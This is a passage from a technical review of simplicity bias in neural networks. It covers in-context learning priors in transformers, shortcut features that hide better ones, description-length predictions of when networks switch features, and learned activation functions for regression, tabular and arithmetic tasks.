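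The order of learning affects the final function if training stops early. This could matter for language models, since developers often stop training them while the loss is still falling. But the resulting bias would come from the training process, and random sampling from the posterior would not reproduce it.

### Simplicity inside the prompt

A trained language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. A model that learns this way has a second prior, over the functions that might have produced the examples. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) tested whether this prior favours simple functions.

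They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, with a new function f for each sequence. Every function was a sum of waves with frequencies from 1 to 10 and random strengths. To see which function a transformer had inferred from a prompt, they queried it at many inputs and broke its answers down into waves. With only two examples in the prompt, many functions fit, so a preference for low frequencies should have been easy to see, but all the frequencies were about equally strong.

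When Panwar and colleagues trained the transformer on a mixture of ten classes of function, with maximum frequencies from 1 to 10, it now favoured low frequencies when given few examples. The training data explain this preference, because frequency 1 occurs in all ten classes, frequency 5 in six and frequency 10 in only one. When they shifted the data toward high frequencies, the transformer favoured those instead. They conclude that transformers add no bias of their own but reflect the distribution of their training data.

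That conclusion is convincing for this experiment, which had an unlimited supply of training functions. By the cost formula, the prior over weights has almost no influence when N is very large. The same paper also reports a linear regression experiment with a fixed set of training tasks. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the transformer first learned a general method that also worked on new tasks, but with further training it partly lost this method and moved toward memorising the training tasks. With 4,096 tasks or more, it kept the general method. A general method takes fewer bits to describe than a list of hundreds of tasks, so a simplicity bias in the weights is a plausible explanation, which the researchers also suggest.

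Later work found a preference for simplicity that does not require simple functions to be more common in the training data. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) used Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of previous ones. That number is one in a first-order chain and three in a third-order chain. Any first-order chain is also a third-order chain that ignores two of the three symbols, so the complex explanation always fits a first-order sequence at least as well. The researchers trained a transformer on equal numbers of sequences of each kind. Given a new first-order sequence, the transformer based its predictions on one previous symbol.

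Bayes' rule produces this preference because the third-order class spreads its probability over many more possible chains. For a sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the log-probability under order s is approximately

(log-probability under the best-fitting chain of order s) − ½ V^s (V − 1) ln T

With three symbols and a sequence of length 300, the penalty is about 17 for a first-order chain and 154 for a third-order one. The third-order chain therefore has to fit much better to be chosen, which it does when the sequence is third-order and long enough.

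The transformer still needed simple tasks in its training data. When Deora and colleagues trained one only on third-order chains, its predictions for first-order sequences did not match first-order statistics. This agrees with the earlier finding that the training data determine the prior in the prompt. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that the training data also determine whether a language model favours an English grammar rule based on sentence structure or one based on word order.

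Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple rule, copying the first bit of a string, and a more complex one, taking the majority of three bits. On new strings where the rules gave different answers, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple one. The test used 50 prompts and a single pair of rules. Neither this test nor the earlier one of GPT-3 on integer sequences can show whether the bias comes from the architecture or was learned from human text.

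*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) gives a more general reason why training on next-token prediction might produce this behaviour. The loss over a whole sequence is a prequential code length, so a low loss requires a learner that makes few errors and finds a good model from few examples. Training again rewards simplicity in the sense of fast learning on the training sequences.

### A simple cue that hides a better one

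In all these cases the simple answer was right, or at least as good as the alternative. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which it was less accurate. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the boundary between the classes needs. Each example had 50 features. The simplest feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, except in 10 per cent of examples, where it was uninformative, so a rule based on it alone was right 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted the label perfectly, but only through a pattern of seven alternating bands.

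Fully connected networks reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, while shuffling all 49 reliable features made no difference. The networks could learn the reliable features, because they reached 100 per cent when the researchers removed the simple one and kept the same number of examples. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem.

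Accuracy on the training set was 98 to 99.9 per cent, so the networks had memorised most of the examples that the simple feature could not explain. Requiring zero training error does not exclude such a solution, because a simple rule plus a list of exceptions fits the training set as well as the true rule does. It is unknown whether this solution also has a higher prior probability than the true rule, since Shah and colleagues did not compare training with random sampling. The optimiser may have found the simple feature first and then had too little remaining error to learn from.

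They found the same pattern with standard image classifiers. Each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to predict the label. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two other networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs by themselves with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

The description-length formula predicts that such a preference should end once there are enough data. In the example with 50 features, the simple rule leaves a tenth of the labels to chance, so encoding those labels takes an average of 0.1 bits per example. A perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total description after 10,000 examples. With fewer examples, a network can therefore learn the simple rule even if it could learn the perfect rule on its own from the same training set.

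Marty and colleagues tested this prediction with coloured handwritten digits. Networks had to classify each digit as below or above 5, and its colour also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. For each feature, they estimated the description length and the wasted bits, then calculated the number of examples at which the solution needing fewer bits in total should change. They then trained networks on datasets of many sizes. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

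More data can also make networks generalise worse. In a second version, each image carried a faint pattern from a large bank. The pattern identified the image's source and helped to predict its label, but the networks had to memorise the bank to use it. They used the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns when trained on more. This improved their predictions on similar data but would fail on images from a new source. The preference for simplicity was useful here because it favoured the digit, but enough data overcame it.

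These experiments use artificial cues, but *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm without an obvious shortcut. A network may do worse on a group whose examples are more complex for it to classify, even when each group has the same number of examples.

### Activation functions fitted to the data

If an architecture's components set its bias, changing them should help on tasks that need more complex functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this by learning a new activation function for each dataset. They represented the function as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop moved the points to reduce the loss on held-out data. They then fixed the activation function and trained new networks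 with it normally. They measured a network's complexity by adding up how much its output rose and fell along straight paths between training examples.

In image classification on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a house-number dataset, the learned activations were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, which many current networks use. Standard activations therefore suit image classification well, at least in the small fully connected networks of this study.

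To test regression, the group used the same images but trained the networks to output the class number as a quantity, so that an image of a 7 should produce the value 7. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose from 53.1 per cent with ReLU to 57.2 per cent with the best learned activation. Networks that computed more complex functions were more accurate on the regression tasks, but not on classification. This is an unusual regression task because the clothing classes are numbered arbitrarily. Similar items can have very different target values, so a smooth function is bound to do badly. Predicting a temperature or a price might give a different result.

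On 16 real tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activations closed the gap. Giving each input column its own activation sometimes put the networks ahead of the trees, and on an electricity dataset it produced similarly sharp thresholds. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some of them ReLU was nearly good enough.

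**Delayed generalisation.** On some arithmetic tasks, a network fits its training data long before it does well on new examples, a delay called grokking. Networks with a learned activation function mastered modular addition about ten times faster, and the delay almost disappeared. Across 22 such tasks, average accuracy was 19.9 per cent with ReLU and 61.5 per cent with a single activation function learned on all the tasks together. Functions learned separately for each task averaged 54.0 per cent, so the search evidently did not always find the best one. Some networks with learned activations began to overfit after long training, but the ReLU networks did not.

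Teney and colleagues also randomly changed the weights of networks trained on the electricity data. The changed versions of the most accurate network computed much more complex functions than the changed versions of the ReLU network. This connects the improvement to how much of weight space complex functions occupy, though only near one trained network of each kind. Complexity is not the whole explanation, because on the house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same level of complexity.

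Modular addition, like parity, has a very short program, but a plot of its outputs has many sharp jumps. ReLU networks are biased toward smooth functions, which is the wrong kind of simplicity for these tasks.

### One transformer for arithmetic and text

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to transformers. They replaced the activation function and the softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights) with curves learned from data. They then trained new transformers with each set of curves on every task to see whether a design that suits one task also suits another.

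On short algorithmic tasks such as four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, transformers with learned curves reached high accuracy two to three times faster, and their results varied less between runs. But most of these designs helped only on the task their curves were learned on or a closely related one, and many did worse than a standard transformer on other tasks.

The gains on language were much smaller. On TinyStories, the change in next-token accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.4, depending on model size. Computer code benefited somewhat more than English. Designs learned on one language or code dataset worked about equally well on the others, so these tasks seem to need similar biases. Replacing the softmax usually did not help.

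These results weaken Goldblum and colleagues' idea that one preference for simplicity suits nearly all real problems. They support the narrower claim that the standard transformer is close to a good design for text but far from one for arithmetic. The models were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may vanish with more data. The formula for the total number of bits gives a reason to expect this, since a poor prior adds a fixed number of bits while the benefit of a better solution grows with every example.

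### Reinforcement learning and generative models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. No study seems to have compared the behaviour it learns with that of random networks that earn the same reward. Such a comparison would need a new definition of the posterior, because the agent's actions determine the data it sees, so there is no fixed training set S. The existing work concerns architecture. *SimBa* (2024) measures the simplicity bias of networks for reinforcement learning by the average frequency of the functions they compute, as *Neural Redshift* did for small networks. Other researchers have tried sine activations and similar changes because they suspect that the usual preference for low frequencies is too strong for these tasks.

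*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found that standard diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn simple statistics before complicated ones. It used modified copies of the CIFAR-10 image dataset that keep only some of its statistics. Nobody appears to have measured which distributions of images untrained diffusion models tend to produce, or whether that tendency persists through training.
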